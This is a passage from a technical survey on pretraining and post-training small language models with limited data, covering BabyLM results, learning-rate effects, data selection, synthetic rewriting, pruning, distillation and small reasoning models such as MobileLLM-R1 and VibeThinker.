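GPT-BERT won in 2024, and the organizers retrained it as a baseline under the new limit on passes through the training data. It learns to predict the next token and to fill in hidden ones. The winner in the 10-million-word category also learns to fill in hidden tokens, but its training concentrates on the ones it predicts least accurately. The winner in the 100-million-word category was a diffusion model, which learns to restore text with varying amounts hidden. It scored well below GPT-BERT.

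Many teams tried curriculum learning, which orders the text from easy to hard, but the best results came from changes to the training objective or the architecture. More compute did not reliably give better scores in either track. A new track let entrants use feedback from a larger model. The winning model there wrote stories that a Llama model graded, and it scored 54.4, lower than a plain GPT-2 trained on 100 million words.

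The 2026 round keeps the two word limits and the limit of ten passes. *BabyLM Turns 4* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced a multilingual track, in which entrants train one model on 100 million tokens of English, Dutch and Chinese. One entrant reports, in a model card on FriendliAI, an average score of about 45 to 47, against 38.9 for the best baseline. The model scored 84.7% on English grammar but only 57.8% on MNLI, a test of recognizing how two sentences are related, where guessing gives about 33%.

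### Gains that depend on the language

Methods tested on English may not work for languages with little training text. In one technique, a model first trains on artificial sequences of nested brackets, which may prepare it for the structure of real sentences. A study reported that this reduced the amount of English training text needed by a third, based on a single run of a one-billion-parameter model.

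*Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (Riazhskykh, Luu and Bojar, 2026) repeated the experiment in six languages, with three random seeds for every setup. For the smallest models, seven of the eight English setups helped with all three seeds. In Albanian, Czech, Danish, Dutch and Finnish, only 13 of 40 did, and most of the others helped with some seeds and hurt with others.

Training on the kind of language children hear is no more dependable. *BabyBabelLM* (2025), a collection of child-oriented text in many languages, cites a finding that speech addressed to children does not consistently help models learn grammar in English, French or German.

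### The best size for a given amount of text

Gülbahar, Edman and Fraser (2026), in *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers*, measured how the best model size changes between 10 million and 100 million words of training text. They trained ordinary 12-layer transformers with 13 million to 1.2 billion parameters for ten passes over the text.

Among models trained on 10 million words (about 13 million tokens), one with 28.7 million parameters had the best average score. With 100 million words, the largest model tested had the best average, so an even larger one might have scored higher. Both models have more parameters than their training text has tokens, not counting repeated passes over the text, whereas under the Chinchilla ratio tokens far outnumber parameters.

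The best size also depended on the task. Grammar scores leveled off early as models grew. Scores on COMPS, which tests whether a model knows the properties of things, kept rising with size when models trained on at least 50 million words. Gülbahar and colleagues suggest that COMPS depends more on memorized knowledge.

These optimum sizes apply only to one training recipe, which used the ordinary weight decay of 0.1 without retuning it for each size. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that with stronger weight decay, larger models might have performed best at 10 million words too.

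Gülbahar and colleagues instead tried to use more compute without adding parameters. Their recursive transformer applies one layer 16 or 24 times, much as HRM-Text reuses its stacks. They also compressed the embedding tables in the smaller versions. Their LAMBADA scores count an answer as correct if the right word is among the model's top five guesses.

| Words | Model | Parameters | BLiMP | COMPS | LAMBADA |
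|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | ordinary | 28.7 million | 70.1% | 52.6% | 12.5% |
| 10 million | recursive | 27.6 million | 71.0% | 53.0% | 13.5% |
| 100 million | ordinary | 1.22 billion | 79.7% | 60.7% | 50.0% |
| 100 million | recursive | 124 million | 80.1% | 58.7% | 47.0% |
| 100 million | recursive | 404 million | 80.7% | 60.3% | 50.8% |

The recursive models improved the average by less than one point, and the largest one took more than five times as much compute as the ordinary model. The saving in parameters is more impressive, since a recursive model with 124 million parameters came within two points of the average of a model ten times its size.

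Using similar amounts of extra compute for more passes over the same text made the ordinary models worse. Fifty passes over 100 million words lowered the LAMBADA score from 50.0% to 36.7%. The slowrun entries could make far more passes because they had much stronger weight decay and combined many models.

### What 100 million words can support

When text is scarce, models learn grammar best. Wilcox et al. (2025) conclude from the first BabyLM round that a human-scale amount of text is enough for models to learn robust linguistic generalizations. In the 2025 round, some entries matched a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on BLiMP, a grammar benchmark, but fell short of both Llama and people on GLUE, which tests language understanding more broadly.

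Better grammar scores do not reliably carry over to other tasks. In *Data Efficient Pre-training for Language Models*, Paraskeva, van Duijn and colleagues (2025) trained models with 17 million, 58 million and 91 million parameters on either BabyLM's text or TinyStories. The models trained on BabyLM's text did better on grammar, but not on GLUE tasks after fine-tuning. Gülbahar and colleagues' best model scored 80.7% on BLiMP but only 55.0% on EWoK, where guessing gives 50%. Lower loss on new text was a better sign of progress, since it came with higher scores on science questions in both Kim and colleagues' experiments and the slowrun.

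Models trained on one hundred million words can therefore write grammatical text and, after fine-tuning, do some simple classification tasks. The multilingual BabyLM entrant's reported scores are 77% to 81% on SIB-200, which tests whether a model can identify the topic of a sentence. Models can also answer easy science questions better than chance, but the best results so far come from large models or ensembles.

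Models trained at this scale probably can't follow new instructions. Charpentier and colleagues considered replacing fine-tuning with instructions and examples in the prompt, but found that models trained on so little text could not learn from them reliably. For a useful assistant in a language with 100 million words of text, continuing to train an existing model is more promising than starting from scratch, although Kim and colleagues tested this approach only on mathematics.

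## Which parts of the pretraining recipe lower the requirement

Developers who train small models in English rarely run short of text. They have to decide how much of it to use, which parts to keep, whether to have another model rewrite it, and what shape of network to train on it. Ablations are the clearest way to measure the effect of each choice.

### More training tokens

*SmolLM2* (Ben Allal, Lozhkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how Hugging Face trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on about 11 trillion tokens. The run used 256 H100 chips and cost about $250,000 in computing, too much to repeat with different settings. Instead, the team tested the model after each of four training stages and adjusted the data for the next one. The table shows the model's average scores.

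| Type of test | After 6 trillion tokens | 8 trillion | 10 trillion | 11 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and reasoning | 55.5 | 56.8 | 57.5 | 60.2 |
| Mathematics | 3.2 | 3.7 | 7.3 | 22.1 |
| Code | 8.9 | 10.6 | 16.8 | 23.2 |

Training from 6 to 8 trillion tokens comes closest to a test of token count alone, because the data mixture changed only modestly (more code and a little mathematics). The extra 2 trillion tokens raised the knowledge and reasoning average by 1.3 points and took about 2 × 10²² FLOP, roughly 50 times the compute Microsoft used for all of phi-1.

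The mathematics score tripled over the final trillion tokens, but the team also added its best mathematics and code and reduced the learning rate, which sets the size of each parameter update, to zero. The table can't show how much of the gain came from the extra text alone.

Training on 8 trillion tokens enabled the model to score above chance on MMLU when answering with the letter of an option, which small models often can't do. This fits Du and colleagues' finding that a small model can pass the MMLU threshold if it trains for long enough.

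### When more tokens make fine-tuning harder

More pretraining nearly always improves a base model, but it can make the model worse after fine-tuning. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned saved versions of OLMo-1B from different points in its pretraining on the same instruction data. The version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower on AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions, and about 2% lower on ARC than the version pretrained on 2.3 trillion. Its overall performance was at the level of a version pretrained on 1.5 trillion tokens.

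The harm appeared above about 2.5 trillion tokens, or roughly 2,500 per parameter. A 7-billion-parameter OLMo model showed no harm at 3 trillion tokens, but that is only about 430 per parameter, so it may not have been trained on enough tokens for the harm to appear.

The learning rate falls during training, so these saved versions differed in learning rate as well as token count. To remove that difference, Springer and colleagues trained models of 15 million to 90 million parameters on 4 billion to 128 billion tokens, each with a complete learning-rate schedule ending at zero. They then added random noise of a fixed size to the parameters, which did more damage to models that had trained longer. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate had the same effect, and larger updates made the turning point come earlier. Smaller updates did less damage but also limited how much the model learned from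 fine-tuning.

Later work attributes much of the problem to the falling learning rate. Suppose the loss around a good solution forms a valley with curvature λ. An update with learning rate η multiplies the model's distance from the bottom by 1 − ηλ, so the model bounces out of any valley where λ is greater than 2/η. A high learning rate therefore keeps the model out of sharp valleys, but it can settle into them as the rate falls. In a sharp valley, even a small change to the parameters, such as fine-tuning, raises the loss a lot.

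Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) argue for this account in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*. They fine-tuned four one-billion-parameter models at a range of learning rates. Among versions that had learned the fine-tuning data equally well, those trained with larger updates lost more of their general ability. They acknowledge that the valley argument comes from simpler forms of training and that nobody has proved it for language models.

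If the account is right, developers should skip learning rate decay. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Yano, Kiyono and colleagues, 2026) compares models of one billion and eight billion parameters trained with and without decay. Without decay, the smaller model had a loss 0.071 higher after pretraining, but after fine-tuning it scored 0.3 points above the best model trained with decay, averaged over MMLU, AlpacaEval and a test of truthfulness. The larger model's lead was 1.1 points.

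A lead of 0.3 points could be chance. The difference was much bigger when the researchers added mid-training and compared a constant learning rate with a common schedule, in which the rate falls along a cosine curve and then to zero. Models trained at the constant rate scored 4.5 points higher at one billion parameters and 5.2 points higher at eight billion. Yano and colleagues report that the advantage also holds for overtrained models.

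The size of the learning rate may matter even more than its decay. In *MobileLLM-R1*, a report on Meta's small reasoning models, Zhao, Chang and colleagues (2025) pretrained the same model at four peak learning rates on about one trillion tokens, then gave every version the same mid-training.

| Peak learning rate | MMLU after pretraining | MMLU after mid-training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 27.9% | 36.3% |
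| 0.002 | 27.7% | 34.0% |
| 0.001 | 26.9% | 29.0% |
| 0.0004 | 27.5% | 27.6% |

The four versions looked equally poor after pretraining, yet one gained over eight points from mid-training and another gained nothing. A developer comparing only the base models would have missed this difference. Zhao and colleagues call the study preliminary. The best learning rate also depends on model size. Hugging Face used 0.003 for its smaller SmolLM2 models but 0.0005 for the largest.

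### Selecting general, mathematical and programming text

The SmolLM2 team ran cleaner experiments on data than on token count. It trained identical 1.7-billion-parameter models on 350 billion tokens from either FineWeb-Edu or DCLM, two filtered collections of web pages. DCLM's filter favors text that resembles plain-language explanations and answers to instructions. The FineWeb-Edu model scored 2 points higher on MMLU and 4 points higher on ARC, while the DCLM model scored 2.2 points higher on HellaSwag and 3.9 points higher on a test of common sense. Training on a mixture of the two, with 60% FineWeb-Edu, preserved most of both advantages.

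Filtering for a particular skill had larger effects. To compare mathematics collections, Ben Allal and colleagues took SmolLM2 after 3 trillion tokens of training and trained it further on 60 billion tokens from one collection, mixed with 40 billion tokens of its earlier data. The highest GSM8K score from an existing collection was 14%. The team thought such collections had too many academic papers and too few worked solutions, so they had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model rate web pages for step-by-step reasoning at school level. They then trained a classifier on the ratings and used it to search billions of pages. The strictest selection had only 10 billion tokens, a quarter as many as the existing collection, but doubled the GSM8K score and multiplied the MATH score by six.

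Filtering code for educational quality helped in every major language. For Python, it cut the text from 50.6 billion tokens to 21.8 billion and raised the HumanEval score from 20.7% to 25.6%. For C++, it removed more than three-quarters of the text and raised the score on a similar test from 16.7% to 24.8%.

### How MobileLLM-R1 weighted its data

MobileLLM-R1 comes in sizes of 140 million, 360 million and 950 million parameters. To choose its training mixture, Zhao and colleagues first had to find out what each source of text contributed.

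They began by building three small test collections, for code, mathematics and general knowledge. A classifier and a language model picked out the most educational and reasoning-heavy passages from each source, leaving about 10,000 per source. The researchers then trained a model on all seven candidate sources and seven more models that each left one source out. The contribution of source j is the rise in loss on a test collection when it is missing:

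ΔL(j) = average loss without j − average loss with everything

Leaving out FineWeb-Edu hurt performance the most in all three areas, including code and mathematics. Code from the StarCoder collection helped mathematics more than mathematical web pages helped code, the reverse of what many researchers had assumed. Wikipedia helped with facts but did little for code or mathematics.

Leaving sources out shows whether they help but not how much of each to use. For that, the researchers estimated the influence of individual passages. An influence score predicts how the loss on a test passage would change if the model trained more on a given training passage. It compares the directions in which the two passages push the parameters and adjusts for the curvature of the loss:

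influence = −∇L(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(training)

Here ∇L is the gradient, which gives the direction of steepest increase in loss, and H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes the curvature. H is too large to invert for a language model, so the researchers used an approximation. They scored samples from every source against all three test collections, using ten saved versions of models specialized in each area, and gave later versions more weight. They set each source's share of the mixture in proportion to its average influence per token. This mixture made the model better at predicting the text of standard tests in all three areas than uniform sampling did.

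Pretraining used about 4 trillion tokens in two phases, drawn from about 1.8 trillion unique tokens. The repetition was uneven. FineWeb-Edu's 1.3 trillion tokens appeared less than twice on average. OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical web pages, has only 12.6 billion tokens but supplied 7% of the first phase and 23% of the second, or about 48 passes. By Muennighoff and colleagues' formula for repeated text, 48 passes over the same text help about as much as one pass over 15 times as much new text, so much of that training probably added little.

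Mid-training added two rounds of 100 billion tokens. Before each round, the researchers used the current model to recalculate influence, dropped passages that no longer helped, and adjusted the mixture. After two rounds, most passages had an influence of zero or less, so the researchers stopped.

### How much the selected data helped

After post-training, the 950-million-parameter model averaged 15.5% on the 2024 AIME competition over 64 attempts, which is four or five correct answers out of 30. SmolLM2-1.7B scored 0.3%, despite using about five times as much pretraining compute.

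Pretraining may not account for most of this gap, because MobileLLM-R1 had been trained on millions of long worked solutions and SmolLM2 had not. Zhao and colleagues made a fairer comparison by fine-tuning several models on the same solutions. LiveCodeBench, in the last column, consists of programming contest problems.

| Model | Pretraining tokens | MATH | GSM8K | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
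| MobileLLM-R1 950M | 4.2 trillion | 57.8% | 68.5% | 13.7% |
| OLMo-2 1.5B | – | 53.0% | 58.8% | 11.4% |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 11 trillion | 41.4% | 50.5% | 7.4% |
| MobileLLM-R1 360M | 4.2 trillion | 19.2% | 23.8% | 4.0% |
| SmolLM2 360M | 4 trillion | 5.2% | 7.4% | 3.4% |

SmolLM2-1.7B scored 19.2% on MATH with its own post-training, so the worked solutions alone more than doubled its score. MobileLLM-R1 still scored 16 points higher. The two models with 360 million parameters are the best comparison, since they were trained on nearly the same number of tokens and had the same final fine-tuning. Their 14-point gap on MATH must come from differences in pretraining, mid-training or the instruction tuning that came before the final fine-tuning.

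MobileLLM-R1 also differed in ways other than data selection. During mid-training, it learned from the output probabilities of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The last round included the training questions of GSM8K, ARC and several other tests, at about 1% of the mixture. The emphasis on mathematics and code also lowered its common-sense scores. Before post-training, the 360-million-parameter model averaged 51.0% on eight tests of common sense, while the SmolLM2 model of the same size averaged 56.6%.

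The carmaker Xpeng took a similar route with a 654-million-parameter model for robots and cars, described in *IronLLM* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026). Training it on 6.2 trillion tokens took almost exactly as much compute as training the largest MobileLLM-R1. The developers discarded text that their classifiers rated poor, had models improve the middling text, and used the best text as a source for synthetic data. They report results competitive with Qwen3.5-0.8B and the one-billion-parameter MiniCPM5. This is a second example of a strong model trained on a moderate number of tokens, but the models also differ in architecture and post-training, so the results don't show how much the data helped.

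### Rewriting text and writing it anew

The larger models that wrote the phi textbooks had to supply the facts from memory. Rewriting an existing web page requires less of a model, because the facts come from the page and the model only has to put them in another form, such as questions and answers.

Datology AI, which sells data curation, combined many kinds of rewriting in a dataset called BeyondWeb. *Lessons from Scaling Synthetic Data for Trillion-scale Pretraining* (Maini, Dorna and colleagues, 2025) compares it with RedPajama, a lightly cleaned web collection, and with three other synthetic datasets. For each synthetic dataset, the training text was 40% synthetic and 60% RedPajama. The table gives average accuracy on 14 tests.

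| Training text | 1 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens | 3 billion, 180 billion tokens | 8 billion, 180 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| RedPajama only | 50.7% | 53.5% | 56.6% |
| With web pages rewritten as questions and answers | 52.5% | 55.3% | 58.4% |
| With Cosmopedia (written anew) | 52.2% | 55.8% | 58.6% |
| With Nvidia's Nemotron-Synth (rewritten) | 54.3% | 58.8% | 61.1% |
| With BeyondWeb | 57.4% | 60.8% | 63.7% |

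The 3-billion-parameter BeyondWeb model beat three of the four 8-billion-parameter models trained on other text. The 1-billion-parameter BeyondWeb model also beat the 8-billion-parameter model trained on RedPajama, with about 30% less training compute. At 8 billion parameters, the BeyondWeb model needed 23 billion tokens to match the RedPajama model trained on 180 billion.

Part of that advantage comes from selection, since the company rewrote pages from a filtered collection and RedPajama has little filtering. A set of smaller experiments separates the two. Maini and colleagues trained one-billion-parameter models on 20 billion tokens. Half was always good web text, and only the other half changed:

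| Second half of the training text | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| The same good web text again | 45.5% |
| Ordinary web text | 45.6% |
| More good web text | 46.2% |
| Summaries of the good web text | 46.7% |
| Ordinary web text, rewritten | 48.6% |
| The good web text, rewritten | 49.2% |
| BeyondWeb | 50.4% |

Rewriting ordinary web text improved results by 3.0 points. Rewriting text that the model was already training on improved them by 3.7 points, compared with 0.7 for an equal amount of new text. The rewritten text covered facts already in the training data, so the gain came from how they were presented or from something the rewriting model added.

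### Where the synthetic-data studies disagree

Two other large studies support mixing rewritten text with ordinary text but recommend different amounts and different rewriting models. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters. With large amounts of data, models trained on one-third rewritten and two-thirds ordinary web text reached a given loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on ordinary text alone. Training on rewritten text alone was no faster than training on ordinary text alone.

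Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, trained 1.2-billion-parameter models on 21 billion tokens. They used language models to rewrite web pages as mathematical word problems, tables, lists of common questions, or tutorials. All four formats beat the best ordinary web collection in their tests. Word problems scored highest, at 15.3 compared with 13.8 for the web collection.

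| Study | Measure | Best share of rewritten text | Size beyond which a larger rewriter added little |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues | Loss on varied human-written text | about 30% | 8 billion |
| Maini and colleagues | 14 tests | – | 3 billion |
| Niklaus and colleagues | 12 tests | 60% to 80% | 1 billion |

The disagreement over shares probably comes from what the studies measured. Tables and word problems resemble test questions, so they can raise test scores while making a model worse at predicting ordinary prose. Niklaus and colleagues saw signs of this when tables raised one reading-comprehension score by 18.7 points but lowered the score on HellaSwag, a test about everyday scenes. A developer who wants a model to write naturally has reason to keep the share nearer 30%.

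The size of the rewriter matters more when the instructions are harder. With the word-problem prompt, text from Gemma models with 270 million, 1 billion and 27 billion parameters gave scores of 13.8, 15.3 and 14.8. With a prompt that asked the rewriter to plan before revising, text from the 4-billion-parameter model gave a score of 14.6, compared with 13.7 for the 1-billion-parameter model. Kang and colleagues worked from unfiltered web pages, which may also be harder to rewrite well. None of the studies found a clear benefit from a very large rewriter, and text from a 70-billion-parameter model was sometimes worse than that from an 8-billion-parameter one.

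A model's skill at rewriting training text is also different from its general ability. SmolLM2-1.7B produced the best training text of six model families of about its size, even though only 68% of its word problems had complete solutions. Qwen3 followed the format every time, but many of its outputs began with the same words. Variety seems to have mattered more than correctness. In Maini and colleagues' tests, too, the rewriter with the lowest benchmark scores produced the best data.

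Using a small model as the rewriter largely answers the objection that compute figures for small models leave out the teacher's compute. Writing 10.5 billion tokens with a 27-billion-parameter model takes about 5.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP, nearly four times as much as training the 1.2-billion-parameter model on all 21 billion tokens. Writing them with SmolLM2-1.7B takes about a quarter of that training compute. Neither figure includes the compute for reading the original pages.

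The evidence on generating new text is less favorable and less consistent. Kang and colleagues found that models trained only on generated textbooks had clearly higher loss than those trained on web text, and that the best share of such textbooks for small models with little data was often below 5%. Maini and colleagues found that Cosmopedia's textbooks and articles were about as useful as plain summaries of web pages. The phi models, by contrast, gained most on reasoning and programming, which Kang and colleagues' loss measure did not cover.

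Planning textbooks around related source pages may work better. Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rephrasing*, retrieved pages on a subject, grouped them by topic, planned a table of contents, and had a model write each section from the relevant pages. Training on these books gave an average score 1.17 points higher than training on pages rewritten one at a time. Splitting the same books into separate sections lowered the score by 1.02 points, so much of the benefit came from keeping related material together. They tested this in the mid-training of a 30-billion-parameter model with 3 billion parameters active per token, and in a smaller comparison with an 8-billion-parameter Llama. A much smaller model might gain less from long, connected documents.

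### Pruning and distilling a larger model

Besides rewriting text, a larger model can supply a smaller one with parameters or predictions. Developers can prune a trained model by removing parts such as whole layers and attention heads, then train what is left. In *Sheared LLaMA* (2023), Xia, Gao and colleagues cut Llama 2 7B down to 1.3 billion parameters and trained the result on about 50 billion tokens. It beat open models of similar size, such as Pythia, using about 3% of the compute needed to train one from scratch. By the 6 × N × D rule, this training took 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, the same as phi-1. Both figures leave out the compute spent on the larger model.

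A pruned model still needs a lot of training data. Meta made Llama 3.2 1B by pruning an 8-billion-parameter model, but still trained it on 9 trillion tokens with distillation. In the SmolLM2 team's tests, it scored 7.6% on GSM8K before post-training, while SmolLM2-1.7B scored 31.1%. SmolLM2 is larger and had more mathematics in its training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pruning, but it does show that a good parent model can't replace suitable data.

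In distillation on the teacher's probabilities, the student minimizes

Σ p_teacher × log(p_teacher / p_student),

which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) works out when this beats ordinary training. It does so if a teacher already exists, or will serve several students, and the student's training budget stays below a limit that rises with the student's size. With a larger budget, ordinary training catches up. If the developer must also train the teacher and wants only one student, ordinary training is generally the better use of compute.

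A developer can reduce the compute needed for distillation by distilling only at the end of training. Training a 950-million-parameter student takes 5.7 billion operations per token, and an 8-billion-parameter teacher adds about 16 billion, so distilling throughout would nearly quadruple the total. MobileLLM-R1 used its teacher only for the last 200 billion tokens, which added about 13% to its training compute. In the researchers' mid-training tests, the selected text gave better MMLU scores than the original mixture whether or not a teacher was used, although the teacher narrowed the gap slightly.

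### Depth, width and vocabulary

A developer can divide a fixed number of parameters among many narrow layers or a few wide ones. *MobileLLM* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), the predecessor of MobileLLM-R1, argued that models below one billion parameters should be deep and narrow. Its models beat the best earlier ones by 2.7 points at 125 million parameters and 4.3 points at 350 million. These gains also reflect two ways of saving parameters: using one embedding table for both input and output, and sharing some calculations among attention heads. Running each layer twice in a row added another 0.7 to 0.8 points.

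Meta did not keep to this advice in MobileLLM-R1. The original 125-million-parameter model had 30 layers of width 576, whereas the 140-million-parameter MobileLLM-R1 has only 15 layers of the same width because its larger vocabulary uses more of the parameters. With 128,000 entries of 576 numbers each, the embedding table holds about 74 million parameters, more than half the model. In the 950-million-parameter version, the table holds only a fifth of the parameters.

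Xpeng's engineers saved about 100 million parameters in IronLLM by using the older Qwen3 tokenizer instead of Qwen3.5's, but the embedding table still accounts for nearly a quarter of the model. They found that several refinements that help large models brought only marginal gains at 0.6 billion parameters. For example, removing a gate from the output of the attention layers made almost no difference to quality. Yang and colleagues suggest that having so few parameters limits such a model more than the design of its components does. Much of IronLLM's architecture is meant to increase speed instead, and with 32,000 tokens of context it generates text more than twice as fast as Qwen3-0.6B.

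### Ranking the ingredients

The ranking below is rough, because the studies used different tests and different starting points.

| Ingredient | Measured effect | Where tested |
|---|---|---|
| Pruning a larger model | about 97% less compute than training from scratch | Llama 2 7B, cut to 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters |
| Mixing in rewritten text | 5 to 10 times fewer tokens to the same loss, or 3 to 7 points | three groups, 0.5 to 8 billion parameters |
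| Higher peak learning rate | up to 8.8 points on MMLU after mid-training | one team, preliminary |
| Filtering for mathematics or code | GSM8K score doubled; 4 to 8 points on code | 1.7 billion parameters; phi-1 gained similarly on code |
| Constant learning rate | 0.3 to 5 points after fine-tuning | one team, 1 and 8 billion parameters |
| Deep, narrow layers with shared embeddings | 2.7 to 4.3 points over earlier models | one team, 125 and 350 million parameters |
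| Choice between two filtered web collections | 2 to 4 points, depending on the test | one team, 1.7 billion parameters |
| Two trillion more tokens, after the first six | 1.3 points | one run, with small changes to the data |

Extra tokens rank last only because SmolLM2 had already been trained on 6 trillion. They would help a model trained on only 20 tokens per parameter far more. Pruning ranks first only for a developer who has a suitable larger model to prune.

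Rewritten text has the broadest support, but the longest experiment on it used one trillion tokens, and its single-style datasets lost their advantage as training went on. The evidence for MobileLLM-R1's influence-based mixture and for the planned textbooks comes from one team each. The mixture is harder to judge because its developers measured its effect on prediction but did not train a complete model without it.

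## What fine-tuning and reinforcement learning add to a small base model

Better text and longer training produce a better base model, and post-training then makes it usable. With post-training, InstructGPT learned to respond to requests, and other small models have learned to do one narrow task or to work through a competition problem over thousands of tokens. Researchers agree that the gains are large but disagree about whether post-training creates new abilities or makes existing ones reliable. The answer affects how small a base model can be and still become useful.

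### One task and up to a million examples

*Pretrained Generative Language Models as General Learning Frameworks for Sequence-Based Tasks* (Fauber, 2024) tested whether small models can learn a task that they can't do at all beforehand. The task was to convert a SMILES string, which represents a molecule's structure as a line of symbols, into the molecule's systematic name. This conversion is hard for people, although rule-based software does it well.

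Fauber fine-tuned each model for three passes over pairs of molecule strings and names from a public database, then tested it on 1,000 other molecules. The table gives the share of each model's names that matched the database exactly.

| Model | Parameters | 100,000 examples | 1 million examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories, eight layers | 28 million | – | 6% |
| GPT-2 small | 124 million | 0% | 7% |
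| GPT-Neo small | 125 million | 0% | 2% |
| Bloom | 1.1 billion | 28% | 68% |
| SantaCoder | 1.1 billion | 24% | 75% |
| OPT | 1.3 billion | 21% | 71% |

Eleven models without this fine-tuning, including a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, scored 0%. A model with about a billion parameters therefore did far better with fine-tuning than one 50 times its size did without it. The comparison is uneven, though, because the larger models' prompts contained no worked examples and Fauber fine-tuned nothing above 1.3 billion parameters.

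The TinyStories models had 1 million to 33 million parameters and had previously been trained only on children's stories. The best one, with 28 million parameters in eight layers, beat two 33-million-parameter models with two and four layers. This fits Eldan and Li's finding that following instructions depends on depth. It scored 6%, nearly as good as GPT-2 small's 7%, but neither model is useful for the job.

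Exact matching gives no credit for a nearly correct name, so it makes these models look worse than they are. GPT-2 small's names were on average 63% similar to the correct ones, measured by the number of single-character changes needed to turn one into the other. A molecule can also have more than one acceptable name.

Developers with fewer examples can train on them more times. OPT's 125-million-parameter model kept improving for 20 to 40 passes, but it needed at least 100,000 examples to get a reasonable share of names exactly right. With 100,000 examples, the 1.3-billion-parameter OPT model scored 21% with ordinary fine-tuning but 0% with LoRA, a popular shortcut that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the rest unchanged. A model trained only to turn names into strings could not do the reverse.

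### Calling functions on a phone

Phone assistants need similar specialization. The model has to turn a request, such as setting an alarm for seven o'clock, into a function call, which requires little general knowledge. *MobileLLM-R2* (Zhao, Chang and colleagues, 2026) points to Apple's on-device model, which has about three billion parameters, and to small models built for calling functions, such as Octopus v2, TinyAgent and Hammer.

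Meta's MobileLLM-R2, released in November 2026, has 2.5 billion parameters. On an M4 Max laptop, Meta measured that the model used 3.0 GiB of memory with its weights rounded to about 4 bits and 32,000 tokens of context. That is less than the roughly 4 GiB an app can use on an iPhone with 8 gigabytes of memory. The laptop took 32 seconds to read a prompt of that length, and a phone would probably be slower.

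The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) tests whether a model picks the right function and fills in the right values. In its standard single-request tests, MobileLLM-R2 succeeded 90% of the time when it had to choose one function from several, but only 45.5% of the time when a request needed calls to several different functions at once. In longer conversations, it succeeded 43.5% of the time. An assistant built on it could handle a single command fairly well but would often fail at a series of commands.

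### Learning long reasoning from a teacher

Reasoning models write out their work before they answer. This work can include failed attempts and corrections, and it can run to thousands of tokens. A small model may not learn much from fine-tuning on a larger model's written reasoning, although that is the obvious way to teach it this skill.

In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned ten models on solutions to the same 7,500 competition problems. One set of solutions came from a reasoning model that wrote at length, and the other from an ordinary model of the same size that wrote briefly. The table gives average scores on five mathematics tests for seven of the models.

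| Student model | Long solutions | Short solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 15.8 | 19.5 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 40.3 | 43.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 32.5 | 33.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.9 | 47.2 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 73.0 | 59.3 |

All five models with up to three billion parameters did better after training on short solutions, and all five larger ones did better after training on long solutions. This consistent pattern is more convincing than any one gap, because some of the gaps are small enough to be chance. On the 2024 AIME, for example, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model solved one of 30 problems after training on long solutions and three after training on short ones. Those two extra problems account for 1.3 points of the 3.1-point gap between its average scores.

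The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 45.9 when trained on a mix of one long solution for every four short ones, higher than with either kind alone. Li and colleagues also found that the disadvantage of long solutions was much smaller for a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already specialized in mathematics. They suspect that small models struggle with long reasoning because they know too little about the subject.

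### VibeThinker and its $7,800 of post-training

Later results show that small models can learn long reasoning very well. DeepSeek had already trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on solutions written by R1, its 671-billion-parameter reasoning model. In November 2025 researchers at the Chinese company Sina Weibo released VibeThinker-1.5B, which scored much higher. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Tiny Model, Big Logic*, compare it with both DeepSeek models and with its own base model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B:

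| Test | Base model | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | VibeThinker-1.5B | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 6.7% | 28.5% | 80.3% | 79.8% |
| AIME 2025 | 4.3% | 22.7% | 74.4% | 70.0% |
| HMMT 2025 (mathematics) | 0.6% | 13.6% | 50.4% | 41.7% |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 0.0% | 16.8% | 55.9% | 65.9% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 16.4% | 15.9% | 46.7% | 71.5% |

VibeThinker matched or beat R1 in mathematics but fell far short of it on GPQA, whose graduate-level science questions require more knowledge. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing would score 25% on average. The base model scored below that, probably because it often failed to give a usable answer. Some of the 30-point gain from further training must come from fixing this.

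The researchers fine-tuned the model, then trained it with reinforcement learning. During fine-tuning, they saved many versions of the model and tested each on algebra, geometry, calculus and statistics. For each area, they chose the version with the highest pass@k, the probability of finding at least one correct solution in k attempts. They then averaged the parameters of the four chosen versions. They reasoned that reinforcement learning would improve a model more if it already had many ways of solving a problem.

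The reinforcement learning favored problems that the model got right about half the time. If p is the share of correct answers in a group of attempts, each problem's weight is

w = exp(−λ × [p log(p/0.5) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/0.5)]).

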